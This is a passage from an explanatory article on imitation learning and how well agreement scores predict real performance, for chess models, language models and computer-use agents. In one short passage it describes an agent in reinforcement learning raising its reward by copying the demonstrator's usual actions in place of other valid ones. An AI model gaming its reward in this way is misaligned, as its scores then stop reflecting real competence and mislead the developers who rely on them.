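When the researchers tested the retrained layers on concepts other than their own, the layers did worse on average than the original in every rating band from 1200 upward. A developer therefore couldn't install one to get a generally stronger player. The concepts also describe only the current position, so the study doesn't show whether Maia-2 can still plan several moves ahead when it imitates a beginner. The effect on Maia-2's rating is unknown because Jiao and colleagues report no full games with the retrained layers.

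For a model that imitates beginners, the blunder was often the correct prediction. A layer that replaces it with the best move would probably make the model play better in these positions but match beginners' moves less often. Low accuracy at finding the best move can therefore reflect successful imitation. It may also understate what the network could do after a small change, which matters if the ability in question is dangerous.

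## Language models trained on human text

Language models learn from web pages, books and code by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), as the chess models did from games written as text. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the people who wrote the text are the demonstrators. When the model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of the situation for the next, so generation is a closed-loop run. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) showed that this standard training method is equivalent to behavior cloning with log loss.

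Held-out log loss is therefore the usual agreement score for language models. Researchers often convert it into perplexity:

perplexity = e^(log loss)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. But developers usually want correct answers, working code or a good starting point for further training, and perplexity measures none of these directly.

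### Exposure bias

During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it continues its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It is a form of distribution shift, so errors can compound as they do for robots and cars.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-2, an early language model. They had it continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512. In place of the human writers, they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. The error at each step was the gap between the two models' predictions. Adding up these errors in human text and in GPT-2's own text gives

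excess error = (error in the model's own text) / (error in human text) − 1

| How GPT-2 picks each token | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text, for comparison | – | 3% |

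Every row for GPT-2 describes the same network, with the same perplexity. Always taking the most probable move often made chess models stronger, but in open-ended writing the same rule made GPT-2 repeat itself. In one example, it wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

Total error grew faster than the length of the text, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic, but it was still small compared with the theoretical worst case. For a 512-step run, the T²ε bound allows 512 times the error expected without compounding, and GPT-2's error was at most 1.7 times that baseline.

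They also found that log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with error in human text but only 0.40 with error in the model's own text. The first correlation is high almost by definition, since log perplexity is that error plus a constant. The second was measured across different lengths of text from one model, so it doesn't show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly. The stand-in for human writers is also a weak standard here, because it had no more exposure to looping text than GPT-2 did.

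He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a language model either human text or its own text to continue and compared the quality of the results. If exposure bias were severe, the model should do much better after human text. For openings of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio of the two quality scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.008. When they shuffled the words of the human text, the ratio rose only to between 1.06 and 1.10. Even after a string of random words, the model returned to recognizable sentences, which they call self-recovery.

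The two studies measured different things. He and colleagues used openings much shorter than 512 tokens and sampled tokens from their model. Sampling also reduced the excess error in GPT-2. Their quality scores mostly count phrases shared with human text, so a fluent but false statement lowers them only slightly.

Errors may do more damage when there is only one right answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) looked at multiplication, where the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a mistake earlier in the answer should not affect it. Yet models predicted the last digit better after correct earlier digits than after digits they had generated themselves. The paper suggests that a model may continue a wrong answer as a wrong answer, which is reasonable as a prediction about text even though it produces incorrect arithmetic.

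### The (1 − ε)^n argument

Yann LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, has argued that errors make long outputs from such models hopeless. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from his seminar materials. If each token has a probability ε of leading outside the set of correct answers, then for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n

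This is the same calculation as for the Cancel agent. With a per-token error rate of ε = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. Halving the error rate only doubles the answer length the model can reach with the same chance of being correct. LeCun states in his materials that the formula assumes independent errors, and calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign.

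Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and never repaired, and that every token is essential.

#### Are errors independent?

Mistakes tend to cluster in difficult material. Suppose 90% of outputs are on easy topics, with an error rate of 0.1% per token, and 10% are on hard topics, with a rate of 9.1%. The average rate is 1%, but 81% of 100-token outputs contain no error, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% on every topic.

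This kind of mixture also complicates the evidence from agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord examined how agents' success rates fall as tasks take humans longer, and found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fitted the data well. A constant rate implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

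Later analyses, including one by Ord in 2026, concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In the example above, 19% of outputs go wrong in the first 100 tokens, but only 9.5% of the rest go wrong in the next 100. The overall rate falls because nearly all the outputs on hard topics have already failed, even though the error rate on each topic stays constant.

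#### Does every token matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into k key tokens, such as facts and logical connections, and a remainder that grammar and context make easy to predict:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

In research by Fang and others, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Perplexity on those tokens correlated with task performance at −0.96, while perplexity on the rest had almost no correlation with it. Scoring only the critical intervals in robot demonstrations also made the scores better predictors of performance.

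If 9% of tokens are key and errors on the others do no harm, a 1,000-token output with a 1% error rate on key tokens is correct about 40% of the time. But if the share stays at 9% as the text gets longer, the chance of a correct output still falls exponentially, though more slowly than if every token were key. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. They based their model on other researchers' findings and haven't fitted it to data.

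#### Do models correct their errors?

In the forum debate *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one reply to LeCun is that a model that writes out its reasoning can detect and correct its own wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun's view answers that the text still drifts away from human writing, and that imitation alone provides few examples of how to return to it.

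Miranda proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track. Let r be the probability of recovering at each step. After n steps, the share of outputs on track is

r/(r + ε) + ε/(r + ε) × (1 − ε − r)^n

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the share settles at 91%. Miranda hasn't yet reported results from the test.

| Assumption, with an error rate of 1% | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
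|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and final | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| Errors cluster in hard topics | 81% | 33% | 0.004% |
| Only 9% of tokens matter | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Each step has a 10% chance of repairing an error | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Models can manage longer outputs when errors cluster or some tokens are unimportant, but in these examples only repairing errors keeps the success rate from approaching zero as length grows. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how often models recover from errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more formal version of the decay argument, simply assumes that later tokens never undo an error.

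Agents do recover from errors, though a small model may not do so often. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two sets of tasks that involve conversation and software tools. The model made errors in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. The paper reports that the agent later repaired 19% of its wrong steps, and that it repaired every error in 14% of the runs that contained any.

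### Step accuracy and run length

The same formula can make progress look better. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around to ask how many steps a model can complete. If each step is correct with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, the run length at which it succeeds with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
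|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the runs an agent can complete at a given success rate ten times longer. An accuracy score that has almost stopped rising can therefore hide rapid progress on long tasks. Requiring a higher success rate makes the runs much shorter. In the table, an agent with 99.9% step accuracy completes half of its 693-step runs, but it can take only ten steps if it must succeed 99% of the time.

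Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't need to plan or to know anything beyond the list. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

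#### Models that continue their own mistakes

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were almost perfect, so the length of the text wasn't a problem for them. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for models of every size, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

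A model trained to imitate text may be correct to predict more errors after earlier ones, because a document full of wrong sums probably contains more of them further on. Lower log loss could even strengthen the effect. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and have had reinforcement learning, behaved differently. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely ones, or because these models work out each turn without referring to their earlier totals.

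In a separate test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with 80% accuracy. Among reasoning models available in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If each model's accuracy per step was constant, it was 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99% respectively. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then account for an 18-fold difference in length.

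Agents on more realistic tasks also make errors in clusters. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step is about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Coding agents often recover because test results and error messages reveal mistakes the agents missed. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) warns that some of this clustering may occur because difficult tasks produce more errors. Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by inserting the errors themselves.

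*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separated the effect of seeing a failed call from the effect of being told that it failed. After a small model's call to a software tool failed, the model usually became more likely to write the same call again. When the researchers removed the information that the call had failed, leaving only its text and a neutral acknowledgment, 83% of the effect remained, so the model was mostly copying what it had just written. The paper recommends keeping the explanation of what went wrong but removing the text of the call. Deleting the failed attempt entirely isn't enough, because that returns the model to the situation that led to it.

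#### Practicing steps and practicing whole tasks

A model that gets better at single steps doesn't always get better at full runs. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update lists, trees and other data structures. They trained one group on single operations, such as inserting a number, and another on sequences of operations. Training on single operations usually improved those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

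The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches and later combined the results. Every model was nearly perfect on single steps, but those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as it got larger. A model trained to imitate worked solutions of whole sequences did well on lengths it had seen in training but much worse on longer ones. Performance declined less with reinforcement learning.

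### Coverage

Most developers train a language model further after it has learned to imitate text, often with reinforcement learning. A lower log loss before this stage doesn't guarantee a better model after it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure, which they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = share of human responses y for which P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N

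Here x is the prompt, P is the probability that a person would write response y, and Q is the probability that the model would. Cov_N is the share of human responses that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than people are, so a lower value is better despite its name. N corresponds to the number of attempts the model gets in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and a checker keeps the best one.

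Suppose every problem in a set has one correct solution, which the demonstrators always write. An even model gives that solution a probability of 10% on every problem. An uneven model always writes the correct solution on 80% of the problems, but gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 on each of the others.

| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss per solution | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Cov_N at N = 100 | 0% | 20% |
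| Problems solved in one attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Problems solved within 10 attempts | 65% | 80% |
| Problems solved within 100 attempts | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The two models have the same log loss because log loss averages the logarithm of P/Q over all responses. Coverage counts how often that ratio is very large. Chen and colleagues prove that a low average limits how often the ratio can be very large, but only loosely. For both models in the example, the limit on Cov_N at N = 100 is 64%.

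Coverage matters for later training because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one. The even model succeeds in one attempt in ten on every problem, so training can reward it on all of them. On a fifth of the problems, the uneven model would need about 100,000 attempts to succeed once. Further training could therefore take the even model close to 100% and leave the uneven one at 80%, although the uneven one starts far ahead.

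Log loss can also make a model look much worse than it is. Suppose people give an unusual answer one time in 1,000, and it does not appear among 500 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives that answer a probability of zero. Its expected log loss is therefore infinite, even though the answer it misses makes up only 0.1% of human responses.

Chen and colleagues show that training on log loss tends to produce good coverage even when log loss remains high. For some simple models, the coverage guarantee hardly depends on the length of the response, much like the log-loss guarantees for whole runs. It requires that the model can represent the human distribution. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, the gap in log loss between the model and the source of its data kept shrinking during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When the model had many attempts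 per problem, coverage predicted success better than log loss did.

Outside such experiments, no one knows the probability that a person would write a given response, so developers can't calculate coverage directly. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved copies of a model. The developer compares each copy with every other copy, counting the held-out responses to which the other copy assigns at least N times as much probability. Each copy's score is its highest count against another copy, and the developer picks the copy with the lowest score.

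Covering human text helps only to the extent that the text contains good answers. If a tenth of human responses are correct, the model needs roughly ten times as many attempts as it would if all of them were. A good imitator will also repeat a falsehood about as often as people do. Exactly how much coverage reinforcement learning needs is unknown.

### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

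Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested such predictions on mathematics problems. They trained hundreds of models in two stages. In the first, called fine-tuning, the models imitated worked solutions written by stronger models. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting the final result from the fine-tuned model. One was its success rate in a single attempt. Another was its log loss on held-out solutions. The third, Pass@64, is the probability that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

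Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual results after reinforcement learning.

| Predictor | Llama, same dataset | Mistral, same dataset | Llama, different datasets | Mistral, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
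| Held-out log loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

When the models had learned from the same dataset, an agreement score predicted their results after reinforcement learning better than their actual success rate did. This seems to be because repeated training on the same solutions makes a model better at producing one answer but less able to produce others. Its success rate rises, but its held-out loss eventually gets worse. The success rate of Mistral models kept rising through four passes over the data, but their results after reinforcement learning improved only through the first two. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised the success rate quickly but led to worse final results.

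Log loss was not useful for choosing between datasets, because each dataset had its own held-out solutions, and some are easier to predict than others. Pass@64 can be compared across datasets, but it requires at least 64 attempts at every problem.

Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of these correlations. Fine-tuning raised its success rate substantially, but its results after reinforcement learning were nearly the same whichever fine-tuned version was used. The correlations therefore apply to models whose final results depend on the choice of fine-tuning.

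Log loss can mislead even when the held-out examples stay the same. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, trained models on general text and then fine-tuned them to translate. When the general text was half English and half French, training on more of it improved both log loss and the quality of English-to-French translations. When the text was all English, training on more of it still improved log loss, but sometimes made translations worse if there was relatively little translation data for fine-tuning. The quality scores also measure agreement with humans, but they do so by comparing a human translation with a complete translation generated by the model.

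### Distillation from the student's own text

The defender of LeCun's view in the forum debate thought that models would need an enormous dataset of their own mistakes, each with a human correction, and that no one would ever produce it. A stronger model can supply much of this automatically. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher model. If the student learns from its own text, researchers call the method on-policy distillation:

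1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates, at each token, the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

This is close to DAgger with a program as the expert.

Scoring student models on their own text instead of the teacher's can reverse their ranking. Suppose a teacher model gives each of two good answers to a question about half of the time, and a bad answer once in a million times. The narrow student gives one of the good answers 99% of the time and the other 1%. The loose student gives each good answer 45% of the time and the bad one 10%. The table shows the average logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities, first over the teacher's answers and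 then over the student's, where zero means perfect agreement.

| Student | Gap on the teacher's answers | Gap on the student's own answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Loose | 0.11 | 1.06 | 10% |

The loose student looks much better on the teacher's answers, because its bad answer rarely appears among them. The narrow student scores better on the students' own answers, where that mistake counts heavily.

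On-policy distillation therefore discourages bad answers, but it may also produce students that rarely give some of the good ones. The narrow student is 50 times less likely than the teacher to give the second answer, so at N = 20 it fails to cover half of the teacher's responses. If a later task needs that answer, the student will rarely produce it during reinforcement learning. Distillation makes the problem easier to detect because the teacher's probabilities are known, so developers can calculate coverage directly.

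The method also depends on the teacher giving good guidance when the student's text contains mistakes. A teacher trained mainly by imitation might continue those mistakes, as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment continued wrong sums. The student would then learn to match the teacher where the teacher is least reliable.

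## Computer-use agents trained on recorded demonstrations

A language model that can also read images becomes a computer-use agent when developers train it to click and type. In behavior cloning, the model learns to predict each recorded action from the instruction, the earlier actions and a screenshot. Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act.

Log loss is a poor measure of such an agent's decisions because most of the text it scores is reasoning. The steps in *GUI-Libra*'s training data average 210 tokens of reasoning. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a stronger model correct the mistakes of small web agents. If the agents were trained on the raw corrections, the corrected action would account for only a few percent of the loss, and the stronger model's reasoning would account for most of the rest. Researchers therefore usually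 compare only the actions.

### What counts as a match

The usual score is step success rate, the share of recorded steps at which the agent's action passes a set of matching rules. GUI-Libra's automatic check requires the same type of action, such as a click or a swipe. A click must also land inside the box around the recorded target, and typed text must share enough words with the recorded text:

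F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words the agent typed + words in the recording) > 0.5

If the accountant typed "Acme Ltd invoice 2041" and the agent types "Acme Ltd invoice 2014", three of the four words match. F1 is 0.75, so the agent passes even though it entered the wrong invoice number. *OpenCUA* compares text character by character, requires exactly the same keys for a keyboard shortcut, and gives credit for ending the task only if the agent does so at the right step.

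Errors in the recordings limit how high an agent can score. GUI-Libra found wrong action types or click positions in roughly 20% of AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings. A flawless agent would have scored about 80% on it, so GUI-Libra corrected the data before testing its own agents.

Some benchmarks also report whole-task success, which requires a match at every step.

### A valid route that scores zero

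One task in OpenCUA's online tests is to reopen the last closed browser tab. Suppose the demonstrator used the browser's menu, but the agent presses Ctrl+Shift+T.

| Step | What the screenshot shows | Recorded action | Agent's action | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The browser without the tab | Open the menu | Ctrl+Shift+T | No |
| 2 | The open menu | Open the history list | Ctrl+Shift+T | No |
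| 3 | The history list | Click the latest page | Ctrl+Shift+T | No |
| 4 | The reopened tab | End the task | End the task | Yes |

The agent has a step success rate of 25% and a whole-task success rate of zero. In a closed-loop run, it would press the shortcut once, see the tab and stop. If it instead used the open menu at steps 2 and 3, its step success rate would rise to 75%, but its whole-task success rate would still be zero.

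OpenCUA reports that one agent used the menu in some runs and the shortcut in others. It also notes that agents may fail on harder solutions, and the menu takes more steps than the shortcut. Training this agent to match the recording, which uses the menu, could therefore make it less reliable.

### Two opposite biases

The step success rate understates competence because it counts valid alternatives as errors. But the evaluation also returns the agent to the recorded path after every step, which inflates the rate. In OpenCUA's online tests, a stray click or a forgotten click on "Save" was enough to turn a correct solution into a failure, whereas on a recording either slip counts as only one wrong step.

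Whole-task success mostly avoids the second bias, because an agent that matches every recorded step will follow the same path when it acts alone, provided the website hasn't changed. Apart from errors that the matching rules let through, whole-task success is therefore a lower bound on the agent's online success rate, but it can be far below the actual rate. An agent that takes a valid alternative at 10% of steps and makes a fatal mistake at 2% completes 82% of ten-step tasks but matches every step in only 28%.

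Ishmam and Marino tried to reduce the second problem during training. In their method, a stronger model reads a small agent's failed run, finds the first mistake and rewrites the agent's reasoning and actions from there on. This resembles DAgger, except that it also corrects the notes and plans that the agent will reread later. On a set of web tasks, the resulting agents succeeded 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points more often than agents trained by other methods, including behavior cloning. Part of the gain may come from other changes, since the stronger model also imitated the small agent's writing style.

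### The GUI-Libra theorem

GUI-Libra includes a theorem that covers both biases. It gives a minimum for the online success rate in terms of four quantities:

- H is the number of steps in a run.
- M is the average probability the policy gives to the recorded action in the recorded situations.
- η is the average probability it gives there to valid actions that the person didn't demonstrate.
- C measures the mismatch in visited situations. It is the largest factor by which any situation is more common at some step of the agent's runs than in the recordings as a whole.

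success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The term in brackets is the probability of an invalid action in a recorded situation. As in Spencer and colleagues' bound, the probability at any step of the agent's own runs is at most C times as high. Adding up these probabilities over H steps gives an upper bound on the chance that a run contains an invalid action. The theorem assumes that a run with no invalid actions succeeds.

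The table uses illustrative numbers for ten-step tasks.

| Agreement (M) | Valid alternatives (η) | Invalid actions | Mismatch (C) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 30 | 70% |
| 80% | 19% | 1% | 10 | None |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 10 | None |

The agent with 60% agreement has a better guarantee than the one with 95%, because nearly all its disagreements are valid alternatives. For the agent in the bottom row, the theorem can't rule out failure, but it doesn't predict it either.

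C is at least 10 in these examples, even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. In the theorem, a situation includes the agent's history, so each situation can occur at only one step. Only a tenth of the recorded situations come from any given step, so a situation is ten times as common at its own step as in the recordings overall. The guarantee therefore weakens with the square of the run length, as the T²ε bound does. Comparing each step with the same step in the recordings would remove one factor of 10 and raise the guarantee in the top row to 99%.

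The theorem also requires that the agent never reach a situation missing from the recordings, which is rarely true in practice. Once the agent has pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, its history differs from the demonstrator's, and the theorem applies only if someone else recorded that route. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying the two quantities that a step score leaves out.

#### Keeping the agent close to its starting point

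GUI-Libra's second stage of training uses reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for matching the recorded action. The agent can increase its reward by choosing the demonstrator's usual actions in place of other valid ones. M then rises and η falls by the same amount, but the agent is no more likely to choose a valid action than before.

To counter this, training adds a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for moving away from the model that imitation produced. Limiting this movement provably limits how far C and η can grow, but the limit on C is very loose. If the divergence is at most 0.02 in every situation and the rarest situation makes up one in 10,000 of those recorded, C could still rise by 20,000 over ten-step runs.

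Experiments support the penalty better than the theory does. The researchers compared step success on AndroidControl with success on AndroidWorld, where agents operate phone apps, for copies of their models saved during training. The correlation between the two was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. However, the reported significance levels imply only about 14 copies in each group, so chance could explain the difference. Each group also mixes two sizes of model, which could raise both correlations if the larger model did better on both benchmarks.

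### Cases where agreement misjudged the agents

An early comparison shows how far step scores can mislead. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, introduced SeeAct, in which GPT-4V looks at a screenshot, describes the next action and then picks the matching element from a list. They compared it with text-only GPT-4 and with FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained on recordings from the same collection as the test. Each system attempted 90 tasks on live websites while a person watched for harmful actions and judged whether it had completed the task.

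| System | Step success | Every step matches | At most one mismatch | Finished online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 44.5% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 29.7% | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 37.9% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating each element | 63.0% | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The step scores in the table are averages over three test sets. FLAN-T5-XL's covers all their tasks and the others a sample of 90.

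GPT-4 had a much lower step score than FLAN-T5-XL but finished more tasks online, 12 against 8, though that difference could easily be chance. SeeAct with GPT-4V provides much stronger evidence, because it finished 34 tasks despite also having a lower step score than FLAN-T5-XL.

The two biases affected these systems differently, so no fixed adjustment to the step scores would have ranked them correctly. FLAN-T5-XL had at most one mismatched step in 24.4% of tasks but completed only 8.9% online, so a single mismatch was often enough to stop it. The same measure greatly understated how many tasks SeeAct with GPT-4V could complete online. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap between offline and online results to tasks having many workable plans, while the recording shows only one. GPT-4V could also sometimes correct its own errors. In one example, it identified a phone number it had entered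 in the wrong format and generated a plan to fix it.

#### Better results online than offline

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents offline and online on similar tasks in Chinese phone apps. The 109 offline tasks averaged five steps. If mismatches were independent and every task had exactly five steps, the whole-task success rate would be the step success rate to the fifth power, which is close to the measured results.

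| Agent | Step success | Step success to the fifth power | Every step matches | Finished online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 38.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three agents did better online than offline. Zeng and colleagues explain that an agent can correct a wrong step online, whereas offline a single mismatch with the recording fails the whole task. Scores were probably also higher online because valid alternative actions count as mismatches offline.

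UI-TARS-1.5-7B provides the fairest comparison because the online versions of the UItron agents had extra reinforcement learning, which may explain part of their improvement. The UI-TARS comparison is still imperfect, because the researchers dropped 23 tasks that they couldn't run reliably online and used a language model to judge the outcomes. The gain of 9.6 percentage points is about eight tasks out of 86.

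Both tests ranked the three agents in the same order. A developer could therefore have used the recordings to choose among them, but not to estimate how often the chosen agent would finish.

### Cases where agreement predicted success

OpenCUA provides the best evidence for step scores. Its offline benchmark contains 100 tasks on Windows and macOS, averaging about 18 steps each. The researchers reviewed each task by hand, removed redundant actions and listed several acceptable actions where they saw more than one. With such a list, both Ctrl+Shift+T and the menu could count as correct at step 1 of the browser task.

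Step success had a clear positive relationship with online success when agents had at most 15 steps. The online tasks come from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications.

| Agent | Pointer actions | Ending the task | All steps | Finished online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.6% | 41.5% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.2% | 50.5% | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 71.7% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 26.0% |
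| OpenCUA-7B | 79.0% | 44.3% | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 81.9% | 55.7% | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The rank correlation between step success and online task completion for these five agents is 0.90. The relationship is steep, since six points in step success separate an agent that finished 4.4% of the online tasks from one that finished 26%. It also held across operating systems, because the online tasks ran on Ubuntu.

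The one reversal involves OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B. OpenCUA-7B was better at clicking but much worse at ending the task at the right moment, a step that occurs only once per task and so counts little in the average. It had also trained on recordings collected in the same way as the test data, which favors it in the offline test. Its online result varied by about three points between runs, so the two agents may be equally good.

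The 15-step limit probably strengthens the correlation. OpenCUA argues that the step score measures an agent's first choice, and that an agent with few steps has little room to recover from a bad one. Recovery matters more when agents have more steps, and the score doesn't measure it.

Online results also vary between attempts. One OpenCUA model finished 20.1% of tasks in a single attempt with up to 50 steps, but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts. This happened even though the model always chose its most probable output and started from nearly identical screens, with differences as small as the system date. A step score can't predict which attempts will succeed.

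GUI-Libra's results show a similar relationship over a wider range of agents. Thirteen single-model agents have both an AndroidControl and an AndroidWorld score, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.86. But the agents trained on the recordings again compare better with other agents offline than on AndroidWorld. GUI-Libra-7B, which was trained partly on AndroidControl, had a step success rate of 59.3%, compared with 49.0% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Both finished 29.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks.

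Step scores were less helpful for smaller decisions. The researchers trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to imitate the same recordings in three ways.

| Training method | Step success, AndroidControl | Finished, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before every action | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Some examples without reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| The same, with extra weight on actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |

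The success rate more than doubled while the step score barely changed. The score came from only 398 steps, so its uncertainty was about five points either way, too large to detect a modest improvement.

### Merging several human routes

Listing acceptable actions by hand is slow, so *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines recordings of several people doing the same phone task. A program identifies screens that are effectively the same and joins the recordings there, producing a graph whose points are screens and whose links are human actions. An agent succeeds if its actions follow links to the end of the graph and it then declares the task finished. Clicks may be up to 50 pixels off.

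If one person in the browser example used the menu and another used the shortcut, both routes would count as correct. So would a route that starts like one recording and finishes like another. A route nobody recorded still counts as wrong, and so does a mistake the agent could have repaired, unless someone recorded the repair.

The agents scored much lower on these graphs than in live apps. GUI-Owl-1.5, for example, finished 68% of the live tasks and 20% of the recorded ones. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 across nine agents, too few to distinguish it from zero. The recorded tasks were different from the live ones and involved payment, travel and other apps that the researchers couldn't easily test live, so these figures don't measure how well the graph method works.

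One agent's failures in live runs suggest that scores should measure how well an agent understands requests and plans its work. Zhan and colleagues examined all 63 failures of an agent called AutoGLM. They traced 36 to misunderstanding the request or not recognizing that the agent couldn't fulfill it, and 21 to poor planning or losing track of progress. Misplaced taps and malformed actions caused only two.

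### Predicting what a real user will do

The requests in ElderBench came from interviews with 28 older adults, and many left the goal partly unstated, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." When the researchers rewrote 100 of them as clear instructions, AutoGLM succeeded on 61, up from 37. A mismatch with the human's action can therefore mean that the agent misread the goal, even if it would have known how to achieve it.

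The problem is greater for a model that predicts what a shopper will do next, because a record of someone browsing usually includes no instruction. The model has to guess both what the person wants and how they will go about it. Suppose 30% of shoppers on a page scroll down, 20% open the first product, and 5% take each of ten other actions, one of which is buying the item in their basket. Two models could predict their behavior as follows.

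| Model | Match with the shopper's action | Simulated shoppers who buy |
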